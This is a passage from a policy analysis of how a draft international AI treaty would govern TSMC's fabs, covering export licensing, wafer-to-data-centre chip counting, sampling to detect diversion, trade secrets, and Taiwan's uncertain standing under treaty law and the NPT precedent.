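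TSMC's older fab in Nanjing is subject to the same discretion. Its standing permission to receive American equipment expired at the end of 2025, and TSMC now needs a new licence every year, according to The Tech Portal's *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026). If Taiwan aligns its law with America's, a change of policy in Washington would probably lead to a change in Taipei, so Taiwan's new controls would add enforcement but little stability.

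If a treaty relied on these export controls, Beijing would have to trust Washington's account of how many chips TSMC had made and where they went, because it would have no independent way to check. Companies send their licence applications to BIS, which normally keeps them confidential. Outsiders learned how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for China only after Congress published documents.

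The trade agreement could obstruct a treaty. It commits Taiwan not to cooperate with China on AI science and technology, and the Global Taiwan Institute reads this as ruling out agreements with Beijing in that field. A treaty with an international inspectorate might not count as such cooperation, but a separate inspection agreement that Beijing also signed might. Washington would have to make clear that the clause did not apply.

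Export law could still help enforce a treaty once both powers had joined it. Washington could refuse licences for chips that the treaty's inspectors had not counted, and TSMC would have strong reasons to comply. But the inspectors would have to enter the fabs to count them, and American export law gives them no right to do so.

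## What a treaty would require of TSMC's factories

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, a factory that the treaty body cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so TSMC would have to admit inspectors to keep producing them. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The best guides to what TSMC would have to do are therefore other proposals and the records that a chip factory needs anyway.

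### The terms of Article VI

Monitoring would run from fabrication until the finished chips were in a declared data centre. It would cover logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and server assembly. At TSMC, this would include the advanced fabs, test floors and CoWoS packaging lines, in Arizona as well as Taiwan.

The harshest clause would halt production wherever monitoring was missing or impossible, until the treaty body declared the arrangements acceptable. Owners of existing chips would get 120 days to declare them, but Article VI has no grace period for factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could begin continuous monitoring of fabs in less than a year. If setting up monitoring took six months and TSMC made no AI chips in the meantime, the world would lose more than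 20 million H100-equivalents at the rate projected for late 2026. Governments could avoid most of that loss by installing the monitoring equipment before the treaty took effect.

Beijing could also keep the fabs closed by vetoing the declaration that TSMC's monitoring was acceptable. Washington could do the same to SMIC, and that risk might restrain both sides, but TSMC has far more production to lose.

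The rules on transfers depend on the goods and the buyer:

| Goods | Between parties | To non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of refusal |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Consent of the whole Executive Council | Presumption of refusal |
| Other chips at 28 nm or better, and equipment for them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

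Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep producing long after its government had left the treaty. But the same machines print phone chips and AI chips. The draft's definition of AI chipmaking equipment covers lithography, etching, testing and packaging machines, which is most of what TSMC buys. Read strictly, the draft would require American and Chinese consent for every new ASML machine, even one going to Arizona. The last column would also apply to Taiwan, unless a special arrangement treated it like a party to the treaty.

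Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap the yearly output of AI chips, so that no party can build up a surplus and then leave the treaty. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth, but the draft gives no number. If the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 lasted five years on average, replacing them would take about 11 million a year, a third of the output projected for 2026. A cap near that level would leave TSMC with far more AI chip capacity than it could use. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to impose or raise a cap.

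### Limits on TSMC's research

Article VIII could affect TSMC's business more than any inspection. It restricts research that would speed progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The treaty body would classify such research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited.

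Scher and colleagues include hardware for two reasons. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide. Inspectors can track chips today largely because making them takes huge, complicated factories, so a simpler manufacturing method could undermine the whole scheme.

TSMC develops each process for many kinds of customer, and the draft has no test for when a shared process counts as AI-relevant. A14, the node due in Taiwan in 2028, would improve both phone processors and AI chips. On a strict reading of the draft, TSMC would have to stop at 2 nm. Even the routine work of tracing faults is arguably an advance in fabrication. In the simple defect model, halving the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre gives 50% more working H100 dies per wafer. The treaty body could permit this work as controlled research, but TSMC would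 then need foreign approval for something its engineers do every day.

A freeze would also need a rule on whether chipmakers behind TSMC may catch up. SMIC, its Chinese rival, could argue that reaching 5 nm, which TSMC did in 2020, only repeats old research. If the treaty body agreed, SMIC could close the gap while TSMC could not advance. China would have to accept inferior factories for as long as the treaty lasted if the body refused.

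Enforcing the research limits would be hard at TSMC, which had about 84,000 employees in 2025. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies instead of individual engineers, because a small group of people could not build a chip factory alone. Counting chips would be no less important under the research limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used are only as good as the share of the world's chips being monitored.

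### What other proposals would add

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections inside fabs and only two include a cap on output. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten classified the MIRI draft and three of the others.

| Proposal | Production tracking | Fab inspections | Output cap |
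|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (2025) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | Yes | No | No |

Scher and Thiergart propose using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and ships nothing without authorisation. They rate this as highly feasible but leave the details of tracking production to future work.

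The other two proposals focus on chips after delivery. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on chips in use and on the people who work with them. Both would still need a reliable list of chips to check, which the fabs are best placed to supply.

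The most detailed scheme for fabs comes from an older paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker adapted nuclear inspection methods to show that they could work for chips, though he did not recommend them as policy. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would record production. Inspectors would compare purchases of materials with declared output, check the building against its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch every exit for undeclared shipments.

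### Counting from wafer to data centre

A workable inspection chain would combine Baker's methods with the factory's records. Inspectors would take a count at each stage and check it against evidence from another source.

| Stage | Count | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Blank wafers entering the line, by design | Wafer purchases, masks in use, machine logs |
| Wafer test | Good and bad dies on each wafer | Map of die positions |
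| Cutting | Dies kept and dies scrapped | Test results, supervised destruction |
| Packaging | Dies and HBM stacks going in, packages coming out | Memory makers' delivery records |
| Final test | Working and failed packages | Output of the packaging line |
| Shipment and installation | Numbered packages in sealed containers | Customer's register of chips |

Suppose TSMC processed 1,000 wafers of dies for Nvidia's B300, with the same yields as in the earlier H100 example. The 63,000 die positions would give 42,000 good dies and 21,000 bad ones. Each package takes two dies and eight HBM stacks, so the packaging line would receive 168,000 stacks and start 21,000 packages. If 97% of those packages worked, 20,370 would go to customers and the other 630 would be destroyed.

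Suppose someone at the plant reported 2,000 good dies as scrap and had them packaged in secret. The die count would still balance, but the 1,000 extra packages would need 8,000 stacks of HBM, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would have a record of delivering them. Hiding the theft would require false records at a second company, often in a second country.

Each chip also needs an identity that nobody can copy. While a die is on the wafer, its position is enough to identify it. After cutting, it needs its own number, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. Better options are a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a fingerprint based on tiny random differences between circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that reliable versions would take one to three years. The chip industry has commercial reasons to want something similar.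 *Silicon Provenance*, from the trade association SEMI, promotes digital records from raw wafer to finished device as a defence against counterfeits and tampering.

The chips would travel from factory to data centre in sealed containers, on vehicles fitted with video surveillance and GPS. Baker suggests that each site should also have to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator could not explain missing chips by claiming to have just shipped them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that disappeared, which would give every company in the chain a reason to count the chips it received.

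After the chips are installed, inspectors could use some of the methods that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes for American export controls. These methods would check where the chips are, who uses them and for what, and could be running in about a year. Accredited auditors could do some of the work, so the treaty body would have to hire fewer inspectors.

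### How small a leak would matter

Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations, but 10,000 would need only 1.2 days.

TSMC makes about 95% of the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026, or roughly 31 million. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is 0.03% of that, though the share could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05% because the sales estimate could be much too high or too low. TSMC makes 10,000 H100-equivalents in less than three hours. If they were all H100s, they would come from about 244 wafers, which fit in ten of the standard boxes that carry wafers around a fab.

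Random checks could catch a theft of this size after the chips were registered. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips that inspectors would need to look for:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

*N* is the number of registered chips, *M* is the number missing and *p* is the desired chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The table uses *N* = 31 million and *p* = 90%, and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip.

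| Chips diverted | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of TSMC's 2026 output | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0.00005% | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.0003% | 710,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.003% | 71,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 0.03% | 7,100 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.3% | 710 |

It is easy to check 7,100 chips a year, but not 4.5 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run takes a great many chips. That argument is reasonable for a treaty aimed at clusters of 10,000 chips, but not for one with a threshold of 16.

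Sampling also cannot detect the theft of chips that were never registered, because it only checks whether registered chips are still there. A thief would therefore do best to take dies before anyone had numbered them, so the count inside the fab has to be nearly exact.

A leak of 10,000 chips would break the treaty's central rule without necessarily bringing superintelligence much closer. The treaty's ceiling is deliberately low, and a training run a hundred times larger would take those chips almost four months. They would draw around 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power draw of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

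Chips already sold leave a bigger gap than any plausible theft from TSMC would. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which tried to trace the owners of 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and another 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Until governments had found most of those chips, a few thousand missing from TSMC would add little to the danger.

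### Where the count could fail

AI chips and phone chips share production lines, so inspectors could not watch only the AI part of a fab. They would have to check that wafers labelled as phone processors really were phone processors. A wafer has no HBM attached yet, and its circuits are far too small to identify by eye. This makes the check harder than Scher and colleagues suggest. They think it is easy because AI chips have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Die area is a better first test, as under the American foundry rule, with packaging records to catch small dies that a customer joins together later.

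Some AI chips use no HBM, so inspectors would lose their best cross-check on them. Groq's first processors, for example, kept their data in memory on the die. MIRI notes that the market for such chips, which are designed to run finished models, has grown since 2024. It expects them to be inefficient for training, if they work at all, but thinks a determined state might train models on them anyway.

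The easiest way for a plant to hide good dies would be to report them as scrap. At the yields assumed here, TSMC would throw away about 16 million AI dies a year. A plant that falsely listed 10,000 good dies as scrap would raise its reported failure rate by only 0.02 percentage points, far less than yields vary from week to week. Inspectors could not detect this from averages, so they would have to see the test result for each scrapped die and watch it being destroyed. The draft counts broken chips as working until their destruction is certified, but it does not clearly apply this rule to dies that fail before packaging.

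Many scrapped dies are also partly usable. A die with 20 faulty processing blocks, eight too many for an H100, might still suit a buyer who could get nothing better. As a safeguard, somebody other than TSMC could retest a random sample of the scrap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes independent testing of this kind for security processors that would enforce treaty rules inside AI chips. It also suggests locking the machines that make those processors to a single approved design. That could work in a small dedicated fab, but is unlikely to work in one of TSMC's, where the same machines constantly switch between customers' designs.

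The last gap arises when another company packages TSMC's dies. The dies Huawei got through Sophgo left the foundry working but unpackaged. The problem will grow as Intel, Amkor and ASE do more of the packaging. The treaty body could require TSMC to send unpackaged AI dies only to monitored plants, in sealed and counted lots.

### Whether monitoring is feasible

Scher and colleagues consider tracking new chips one of the more practical parts of their treaty, mainly because so few factories make them. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three plants produce the world's AI logic dies, though he called this speculative. That estimate excludes packaging and testing sites, and the number of plants is rising as AI chips move to 3 nm and to Arizona. The commentary published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made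 the same argument without mentioning Chinese fabs. The later draft acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Scher and colleagues also point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could watch the gates and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, without needing to enter the plant. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder to monitor, because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do. An H100 die is also small enough to fit in a matchbox, so guards at the gate could easily miss it.

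Koopmanschap and Barten are also optimistic. They believe monitoring a handful of sites would be enough today, because nobody could secretly build a fab capable of making frontier AI chips, and governments could stop production as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail long before the tracking of new chips does. But their analysis leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that make Taiwan a difficult case.

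The cost of inspections depends on whether they interrupt production. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, relative to the world economy, but he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping it. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $47 billion, or roughly $500 million a day. If inspections stopped production for two days a year, as Baker assumes for a nuclear plant, TSMC would lose about $1 billion unless it could make up the output. Instruments that read existing machine logs should avoid most of this loss. The company could also design inspection points into its new plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect.

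A count of finished AI packages, accurate enough to detect the loss of thousands, could probably start within a year. The draft's limit of 16 chips requires a much stricter system that accounts for every die and gives each one an identity that nobody can forge. That would probably take several years.

### Trade secrets

To check the scrap, inspectors would need to know TSMC's yields, which foundries guard closely. Anyone with the die counts for each design could calculate the defect rate of each process. Samsung and Intel would learn how far behind TSMC they were, and Nvidia would learn what its chips cost TSMC to make. The records would also show, before a product came out, how many chips Apple or AMD had ordered for it.

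TSMC's process recipes, such as temperatures, gas mixtures and timings, are worth even more, but inspectors would not need them to count wafers. Cameras and visits are riskier because an expert could learn a good deal from which machines TSMC uses and how it arranges them. A state may have to reveal things that make it less secure to prove that it is obeying the rules. Harack and colleagues call this general problem the transparency-security tradeoff.

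*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that keep most of it private. The paper is mainly about tampering with chips, but the idea also suits counting them. TSMC could, for example, deposit encrypted records every day and unlock only the entries that inspectors picked at random. Because TSMC would deposit the records before knowing which entries would be picked, it could not adjust them afterwards.

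The MIRI draft would make such protection difficult. Article X requires the treaty body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Whatever the inspectors' nationality, TSMC's production data would reach the US government, which owns part of Intel, and the Chinese government, which wants SMIC to catch up. The draft guarantees this access only to those two governments, so Taipei could know less than Beijing about what inspectors had found in Taiwan's factories.

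## Why Taiwan cannot simply sign

A government that wants a say over inspections in its factories normally joins the treaty. But the MIRI draft's preamble describes the parties as states, and Taipei's attempts to join other treaties as a state have gone badly. In 2009 Taiwan ratified the UN's two main human rights covenants, but the UN Secretariat refused to accept the ratification documents.

Most of the resistance comes from Beijing. *Taiwan's Marginalized Role in International Security* (Glaser and Vitello, 2015), a CSIS report that Taipei's office in Washington helped fund, found that Beijing opposes Taiwan's participation even in many bodies that do not require statehood. Beijing fears that Taipei could use a place in them to move towards independence.

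### Resolution 2758

Until 1971 the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations, although it had lost the mainland in 1949. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly gave the seat to the PRC by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to Wikiwand's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)*. The Assembly recognised the PRC's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler, from the UN and all related organisations. The resolution does not use the word "Taiwan", and it does not settle who has sovereignty over the island or whether its people could have separate representation.

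The Assembly had other choices. According to United Nations records, 23 states sponsored the draft that passed. Four days after they submitted it, 22 others, including the United States, proposed requiring a two-thirds majority to expel Taipei, but that proposal failed by 59 to 55. Another American-backed draft would have seated Beijing and kept a seat for Taipei, but the Assembly never voted on it. Beijing's supporters can argue that the Assembly knew about the two-seat plan and chose one China, while Taipei's supporters can reply that the Assembly never rejected the plan.

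China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that the vote settled for good who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. The state newspaper China Daily supports this claim by arguing that China changed its government in 1949 but remained the same state, so the new government inherited sovereignty over all its territory. This argument holds only if Taiwan already belonged to China in 1949. The ROC had administered the island since Japan's surrender in 1945, but the 1951 peace treaty in which Japan formally gave it up named no recipient. Beijing, which did not sign that treaty, relies on wartime Allied declarations that Taiwan would return to China.

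Taipei holds that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 dealt only with China's seat and gave Beijing no right to represent Taiwan, which it has never governed. The *UNGA Resolution 2758 Factsheet* from IPAC, an international alliance of legislators critical of Beijing, adds that the resolution does not bar Taiwan from UN bodies. Washington takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan, but American officials have publicly accused Beijing of misusing the resolution to keep Taiwan out of UN bodies.

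Taipei and Washington have the better reading of the text. But UN officials decide which documents to accept, and their practice is much closer to Beijing's reading.

### Who may join a treaty open to states

Every large treaty has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original text and receives the documents by which states join. For most worldwide treaties, the depositary is the UN Secretary-General. A UN handbook on the final clauses of treaties states that the Secretary-General will not accept documents from the "Taiwan Province of China", and gives Resolution 2758 as the reason.

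Opening the treaty to "all states" would not help. The Secretary-General declines to judge whether a disputed territory is a state, and since 1973 has followed the General Assembly's practice, asking for its opinion when in doubt. Many treaties avoid the question by opening membership to members of the UN or of its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), to parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state the Assembly invites. Taiwan does not qualify this way either.

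One of the dozen states that recognise Taipei could not submit the treaty documents on its behalf either. In 1969 a UN member forwarded a declaration from an entity that called itself a state and wanted to join a convention on war crimes. The UN circulated the declaration but took no action on it as depositary, according to a United Nations summary of the Secretary-General's practice.

The Cook Islands had more success. New Zealand handled their foreign affairs and defence, so the UN did not at first consider them independent. The WHO admitted them in 1984, other agencies followed, and the Secretary-General then began treating them as a state for treaty purposes. No country has a veto over WHO membership, so Taiwan could in theory do the same. But it would need the votes of governments that mostly recognise Beijing, and it would have a great power campaigning against it, which the Cook Islands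 did not.

An AI treaty does not need the UN as its depositary. The MIRI draft names no depositary and has no rules on signing or joining, so negotiators could write their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used the governments in Washington, London and Moscow as depositaries, which let governments that did not recognise each other join through a friendly capital.

Taiwan once used a friendly depositary to join the Biological Weapons Convention. It signed in 1972, after losing its UN seat, and deposited its ratification in Washington. When the United States recognised Beijing in 1979, Taipei's role in the convention lost official recognition, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013). A friendly depositary is therefore of limited use to Taiwan unless it also recognises Taipei. The obvious depositaries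 for an AI treaty would be Washington and Beijing, neither of which recognises Taipei.

A depositary can also reverse its decision years later. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and the UN accepted its ratification in 1997. After the country joined the UN as a new member in 2000, the Secretary-General concluded that it had not been eligible to join the convention before then and cancelled its signature and ratification. Yugoslavia had to join again in 2001. The reversal did the climate convention little harm, but a similar one in an AI treaty could leave years of inspections at TSMC without a legal basis.

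Negotiators could instead open the treaty to some entities that are not states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea admits some self-governing territories, and Hong Kong belonged to the world trade system in its own right as a British colony. Trade and fisheries bodies have also found wording that covers Taiwan. But Britain supported Hong Kong's membership, whereas negotiators would have to persuade Beijing to tolerate Taiwan's. Taipei would also have to accept a label that might suggest Taiwan is part of China.

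### Rules for those outside a treaty

The main code of treaty law, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), covers only written agreements between states. Under Article 3, agreements with "other subjects of international law", meaning anyone who can hold rights and duties under it, can still have legal force. The convention still governs relations between the states in such an agreement, so adding Taiwan would not disturb the obligations between the United States and China.

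Article 3 therefore leaves room for a binding agreement with Taiwan that does not call it a state. But the article only preserves whatever legal force such an agreement already has, and the convention does not define who counts as a subject of international law. Taiwan has a strong case for being one, since it governs about 23 million people and has made agreements with other governments for decades, often through unofficial offices. The international lawyer James Crawford, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, concluded in 2006 that Taiwan was not a state, partly because it had never clearly declared its separation from China. He still thought that international law protected and bound it in important ways.

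Articles 34 to 36 deal with a "third State", one that has not joined the treaty in question. The treaty gives it no duties or rights without its consent. It acquires a duty if the parties intend this and it expressly accepts in writing. It acquires a right if the parties intend this and it agrees, and its agreement is presumed unless it indicates otherwise.

This procedure would suit Taiwan well. An AI treaty could set out a duty for Taiwan to admit inspectors and a right for it to buy chipmaking equipment, and Taipei could accept both in a letter.

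Under Article 37, later changes to an accepted duty need the consent of both the parties and the outsider, unless they have agreed otherwise. That would protect Taipei, but it fits badly with the MIRI draft, whose rules can change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could immediately lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, and the change could stand for thirty days before it needed the Executive Council's approval. Taipei would have to either accept future changes in advance, and lose much of its protection, or keep a power to refuse them that most parties would not have.

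Beijing would probably reject any clause that openly called Taiwan a third state. Negotiators could avoid the term but copy the procedure for third states in Articles 34 to 36, by inviting "any authority that controls a listed factory" to accept certain duties in writing. Because those articles apply directly only to states, the arrangement would have to rest on Article 3 and general principles of law.

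### When a declaration binds its maker

Scher and colleagues also suggest that Taipei could declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles. Beijing could not block this, because a declaration needs nobody else's signature.

In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers stated publicly that France would end those tests after that year's series. In its Nuclear Tests judgments that December, the International Court of Justice held that these statements had created a legal obligation. The judges reasoned that a state binds itself if it makes a public promise and intends to be bound, even if nobody replies or offers anything in return. They then closed the case because France now had a duty to do what Australia and New Zealand wanted.

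That duty was narrow. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. A promise from Taipei to respect the "principles" of an AI treaty would have the same weakness. To be useful, it would have to specify which factories inspectors could enter, which records they could see and how much notice they had to give.

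In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out ten guiding principles on such declarations. Four of them matter most here:

- The declaration must come from someone with authority to make it, such as a head of state, head of government or foreign minister.
- It creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and readers should interpret any doubt narrowly.
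- Its maker may not revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the promise and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.
- It cannot impose duties on other states unless they clearly accept them.

The last principle limits what Taipei could gain from acting alone. Taipei could promise to open every fab, but that would not oblige the Netherlands to let ASML sell machines to Taiwan.

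It is also unclear whether any of this law applies to Taiwan. The Commission wrote its principles for states, and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. But the court's reasoning rested on good faith, and it seems odd to hold France to a public promise but not a government with just as much control over its territory. No international court has ruled on the question for Taiwan, and it is hard to see which court could.

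The treaty could remove the doubt by giving legal effect to a declaration from a non-state authority. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lets certain liberation movements accept the laws of war by writing to the depositary, Switzerland. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, did so in 2015 despite Morocco's objections. An AI treaty could copy this mechanism, though Beijing would want wording that did not compare Taipei to an independence movement.

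Taipei already follows many international rules it had no part in making. Glaser and Vitello write that it voluntarily follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a UN protocol on human trafficking and the World Customs Organization's standards for cargo security, among others. Following these rules is a much smaller sacrifice than letting foreigners control the output of its most valuable industry, so it is only weak evidence that Taipei would voluntarily follow rules on AI chips.

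### How the MIRI draft treats non-parties

Even if Taipei made a binding promise, Taiwan would still face the MIRI draft's restrictions on non-parties. Article I limits their AI chipmaking, and Article VI sets a presumption of refusal for exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The presumption applies to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State", so it would cover Taiwan whether or not it counts as a state.

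If read literally, these clauses would disrupt TSMC's American production as well as its Taiwanese fabs. Each time TSMC flew dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, it would be moving AI chips from a party to a non-party. SK Hynix and Samsung would probably need permission to send the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the same packages. ASML could not expect approval to deliver new machines. The fabs could still buy photoresist and gases, which are not on the draft's list.

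A presumption of refusal is weaker than a ban because the treaty body could still approve exports to TSMC case by case. But Washington or Beijing could veto each approval, so TSMC's investments would depend on both governments staying cooperative for decades.

Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions as an incentive to join, since members can make and own chips without fear of retaliation. The incentive fails for a government that would gladly join but cannot. The earlier treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same flaw, because its Article I also denies non-parties the capacity to make AI chips.

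Article XII is more dangerous for Taiwan than the trade rules. It allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a party or non-party on credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. TSMC makes chips and does not train AI models, so its ordinary production should not count as such an activity. But Beijing could argue that an unmonitored fab on Taiwan was supplying a forbidden project.

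The draft contains safeguards against such abuse. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and a party may not use it as a pretext to take territory or occupy land permanently. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft also directs other parties not to retaliate against actions that meet its conditions, which could complicate an American response.

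Any arrangement for Taiwan would therefore need a clause that treated it as a party under Articles I and VI as long as it accepted inspections. The clause would also have to rule out military action against inspected factories, because Article XII applies to parties too.

Washington and Beijing could later delete such a clause without asking Taipei, because amendments need only the Executive Council's consensus. The Vienna Convention partly remedies this by barring parties from revoking a third state's right if they intended revocation to require that state's consent. The treaty should state explicitly that revoking Taiwan's right requires Taiwan's consent, whatever its legal status.

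### Whose jurisdiction covers the fabs

Several of the draft's central duties apply within each party's "jurisdiction", which the draft does not define. Article IV requires a party to stop forbidden training by anyone within its jurisdiction, and Article V requires it to find and declare the larger chip clusters there. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally covers a party's entire territory. Beijing, which regards Taiwan as its territory, could sign and claim that the treaty already covered TSMC. It would then see no need for a separate arrangement with Taipei.

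The choice between these legal views would change how the draft's rules worked in practice:

| Taiwan's position | AI chips sent to Taiwan | Chipmaking equipment sent to Taiwan | Government responsible for the fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-party | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal | None under the treaty |
| Part of China, as Beijing claims | Presumption of approval | Consent of Washington and Beijing | Beijing |
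| Treated as a party by a special clause | Presumption of approval | Consent of Washington and Beijing | Taipei |

Under Beijing's view, TSMC would have better access to supplies than if Taiwan were a non-party. Taipei could not accept that view, however, because it would make Beijing the authority over the island's factories. Under Article X, the country where a suspected site is located must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and the inspected party helps choose the inspection team. Beijing could claim both roles in Taiwan. The draft also limits these special inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, so each one in Taiwan would leave one fewer for the mainland.

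The claim would also create a problem for Beijing. If Taiwan were within China's jurisdiction, China would have to declare the island's clusters within 120 days. Chinese officials cannot enter any data centre in Taiwan, so China would miss that deadline unless Taipei chose to help.

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in the Ilaşcu case of 2004, which concerned Transnistria, a breakaway region that Moldova does not control. The court held that Moldova still had to take whatever steps it could to protect people's rights there. The ruling does not bind China and concerned a different kind of treaty. But by the same logic, if China claimed jurisdiction over Taiwan, it would at least have to avoid obstructing inspectors travelling to the fabs.

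When Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004, its accession treaty suspended EU law in the areas that the Cypriot government did not effectively control, without giving up the government's claim to them. An AI treaty could similarly define a party's jurisdiction as the area where its own officials actually enforce the law. That would exclude Taiwan from China's obligations and leave the sovereignty dispute open. But Beijing would have to acknowledge in writing that it does not control the island, and it has avoided such admissions for decades.

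Beijing might find a list of factories easier to accept. An annex could give the name, address and operator of each fab and packaging plant, and state that nothing in the treaty affects any claim to sovereignty. The treaty could then direct inspectors to each site without specifying which country it is in. But somebody would still have to issue the inspectors' visas, order TSMC to admit them and punish the company if it refused, and in Taiwan only the government in Taipei can do that.

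## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan as a model

In the MIRI draft's commentary on Article III, Scher and colleagues propose a declaration for Taiwan, backed by routine or special inspections, and they base this proposal on a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-party agreement with the United States.

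The precedent is worth taking seriously, because the IAEA has kept inspecting Taiwan for more than fifty years since it stopped recognising the government there. But Taiwan secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon for much of the first two decades of that period, a fact the draft's commentary on Article III does not mention.

### Taiwan's signature on the NPT

Scher and colleagues mistakenly write that Taiwan adheres to the NPT "without having signed it". The Republic of China (ROC) signed in Washington on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, and deposited its ratification there on 27 January 1970, according to the US government's list of parties, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003). An Australian government list, *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), also includes the ROC. The ROC government still held China's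 seat at the United Nations then and signed in China's name.

Sources disagree about whether Taiwan remained a party to the NPT after Beijing took over the UN seat in 1971. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies holds that it did not, but Washington thought at the time that it did. *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant* (Van Doren, 1972), a secret memo from the US arms control agency, treated the ROC as a party that still had to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The American position is defensible. Resolution 2758 expelled Taipei from the UN and its related organisations, but the NPT is not an organisation, and one of its three depositaries still recognised Taipei.

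That changed in January 1979, when the United States recognised Beijing. The American list now has a single entry for China, with a note that the authorities on Taiwan say they will keep to the treaty and that the United States regards them as bound by it. Beijing joined the treaty in March 1992 and declared in its accession document that Taiwan's signature and ratification were "illegal and null and void".

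The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and China joined as a state that has them. If Taiwan were part of China for the treaty's purposes, as Beijing holds, the NPT would not require any inspections on the island. Inspections continue there because of older agreements and American policy, and Beijing tolerates them.

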